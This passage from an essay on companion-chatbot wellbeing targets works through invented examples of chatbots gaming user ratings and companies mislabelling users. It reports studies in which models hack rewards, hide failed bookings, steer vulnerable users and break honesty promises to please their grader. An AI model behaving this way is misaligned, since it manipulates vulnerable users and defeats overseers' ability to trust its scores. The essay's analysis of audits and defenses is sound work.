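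A model could also learn to do something similar without anyone planning it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot conducts the first wellbeing interview. In 10% of interviews, it happens to ask about the worst part of the user's year before asking for a rating. Those users start with lower ratings, so they later seem to improve more, and the interviews earn an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the others. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of interview in proportion to its reward, the odds of the gloomy kind rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds they are

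(0.1 / 0.9) × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 4.3

which means that about 81% of interviews now begin with the worst part of the year.

Without a control group, it would be hard to tell this apart from real help, or from the natural recovery of people who joined at a low point, as many ElliQ users probably did.

### Raising reports without raising wellbeing

Now suppose the 72-year-old rates each day from 1 to 10. He gives good days a 7 and bad days a 4, and has equal numbers of both, so his true average is 5.5. The chatbot asks for a rating on every good day but on only a third of the bad ones, when it instead keeps the conversation on his grandson. His recorded average becomes

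(3 × 7 + 1 × 4) / 4 = 6.25

without any change in his life. A chatbot could also ask straight after a compliment, or remind him how much better he has been feeling.

The booking scenario in Williams and colleagues' experiment is an example of this kind of gaming. The simulated users gave better feedback because they didn't know the booking had failed, though they would have found out later. Someone rating their own wellbeing may never find out that the rating was wrong, because they have no equivalent of a ticket to check it against.

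### Labelling profitable heavy users as isolated

The remaining way to game a fitted target needs no flaw in the model. Suppose a regulator limits companion chatbots to an hour a day but exempts isolated users. An app charges $20 a month and has 50,000 heavy users who would cancel if it applied the limit. Only 10,000 of them are really isolated. If the company labels the other 40,000 as isolated too, it keeps

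40,000 × $20 × 12 = $9.6 million

a year. It wouldn't need to lie outright. It could define isolation as eating alone most evenings, which describes many people with plenty of friends.

These numbers are invented, but the incentive is realistic. Geruso and Layton found that insurers inflated diagnoses more when they were more closely integrated with the doctors who record them. A chatbot company that classifies its own users is even more closely integrated, because it both assigns the category and collects the money.

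This kind of mislabelling is also hard to challenge because nobody has established how many isolated people benefit from heavy use. A company could therefore defend almost any exemption as compassionate. If the earlier objection is right and heavy use harms isolated people most, the exemption would also hurt the users who really qualify for it.

### Models that side with their grader

Newer research on larger models raises a more general concern. When an automated grader scores a model's answers during training, the model may learn to aim for whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. In reward-hacking, a model takes unintended actions that score well, whether or not it has thought about the score. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can do either without the other. The gloomy interviews could therefore spread through reward-hacking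 alone.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained copies of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training, on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. The models then did a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

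| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when this conflicted with what the leadership wanted. The differences are more informative than the percentages, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before.

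These results are mainly about coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. The results do suggest that a chat model might be most aware of its grader in conversations, where it was trained. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3's developer had published versions of the model from before and after this kind of training. One attempt on one model doesn't refute the o3 results, but it suggests that the effect isn't universal.

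### Whether varied targets encourage reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* suggests why varied training might make this worse. In its toy model, an AI can succeed at each task either by learning that task or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. Learning a particular task helps mainly with similar tasks, but practice at working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. More varied tasks therefore make the AI more likely to learn the second approach. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that learning a task doesn't also make the AI better at satisfying the grader on it.

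*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the mechanism in a small artificial system. A trait that was not itself rewarded became more common if it tended to accompany high-scoring actions, and less common if it tended to accompany low-scoring ones. The habit of thinking about the grader could become more common in the same way if answers that involve it score better.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favors reward-seeking.

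Fitted targets could provide such variety. A chatbot might earn its reward from one user by encouraging phone calls, from another by suggesting a quiet weekend, and from a third by leaving them alone. It would succeed with all three by working out what each user's score depends on. This inference is untested, since none of these studies trained a model on many separate wellbeing targets.

There are also reasons to doubt it. Thousands of targets might count as only one kind of task if they all involve friendly conversation. Caring about what each user needs is also a strategy that works for everyone, so variety could favor that instead. Which strategy prevails probably depends on how often the score differs from the user's wellbeing, which makes the five kinds of gaming above more serious.

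### Why an average target is easier to audit

An average target can be gamed too. A company told to reduce daily minutes could make its chatbot slower or more boring for everyone. Under China's two-hour rule, the company could end each conversation after an hour and fifty minutes and invite the user to start another.

An auditor can check a claim about average minutes by recalculating the average from the usage logs. With fitted targets, the auditor also has to check whether each user had the right target, and can't do that from the logs.

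The freedom to choose targets can create apparent success by itself. Suppose a user's life hasn't changed, and by chance they have a 50% probability of seeming to meet any one of three plausible targets. If the company can pick the target after seeing the results, the probability that at least one looks like a success is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

This assumes that the three targets are independent. Real ones would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still above 50%.

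A simple remedy is to record each target before the period it covers. A widow could still change hers as she recovers, but the new target would apply only from the following month. The company should also publish raw minutes of use alongside the share of users who met their targets. If that share rises from 60% to 80% while nobody's use or wellbeing changes, the targets have probably become easier.

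The average target is easy to check, but it can still be wrong for atypical users. Its errors are at least predictable, while a company that games a fitted target can harm the people it claims to protect.

### How well the defenses hold up

One defense is to have someone outside the product measure how users are doing. A caseworker or survey firm could interview the 72-year-old every three months, starting before he first uses the chatbot. The chatbot then can't pick a good day for the measurement or influence the starting point. Four interviews a year would reveal little about his own response, but interviewing many users gives a good measure of their average change. With 1,000 users and the same random variation as in the last section's example, the average change between two interviews would have a standard error of about 0.045 points, so a decline of 0.2 points would be obvious.

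Outside interviews are less effective at detecting goal-shaping, because the user will truthfully say that he is meeting his new goal. The interviewer should also ask about things outside the goal, such as when he last spoke to his daughter. The company shouldn't train the model on the answers, or the interviews will become another score to raise.

Someone other than the provider could also decide which category each user belongs in. New York's caseworkers already screen applicants for ElliQ, for instance. The provider would need to know only that a user may chat for three hours, not why. Geruso and Layton's finding about integrated insurers suggests that the provider shouldn't pay whoever makes the decision. In UT News, Geruso also recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. For chatbots, that probably means giving little weight to loneliness inferred from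 conversations, and more to facts a caseworker can check, such as whether anyone visits.

Letting outsiders control the categories leaves two gaps. Many isolated people have no caseworker, so they would have to declare their isolation themselves, possibly after coaching from the chatbot. Hiding the category from the model also doesn't prevent manipulation, since the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment identified vulnerable users from other cues.

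Audits by subgroup address that problem more directly. A test of only conversations with vulnerable users would probably find the harm, provided the auditor knows which users to include. If the auditor relies on the company's labels, profitable users wrongly labelled as isolated will distort the results. An auditor can look for this mislabelling by comparing the same people's labels before and after the label became valuable. If the company labelled 5% of users as isolated in the year before an exemption and 14% of the same users afterwards, it would need to explain the increase.

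Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed what their chatbot had learned, and recommend that audits inspect conversations like those used in training. Normally only the company can see these, so an outside auditor would need its permission. Automated judges also detected open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than subtle steering, so people should read some of the conversations too.

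Finally, some limits could apply in every category. For example, a chatbot could be barred from encouraging any user to drop their friends, acting hurt when users leave or ignoring signs of suicide risk, so a false label wouldn't make any of these permissible. Such limits should cover the chatbot's conduct, because a fixed cap on minutes would bring back the average target and its harm to atypical users.

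Even good limits on a chatbot's conduct leave room for subtler ways to game a target. The booking chatbot, for example, stopped lying but began discouraging bookings. A companion chatbot could obey a ban on criticizing a user's friends and still suggest every Friday that the user looks too tired to go out. The 72-year-old's daughter might notice this before an auditor did, but a user with no regular visitors would have nobody to notice it.
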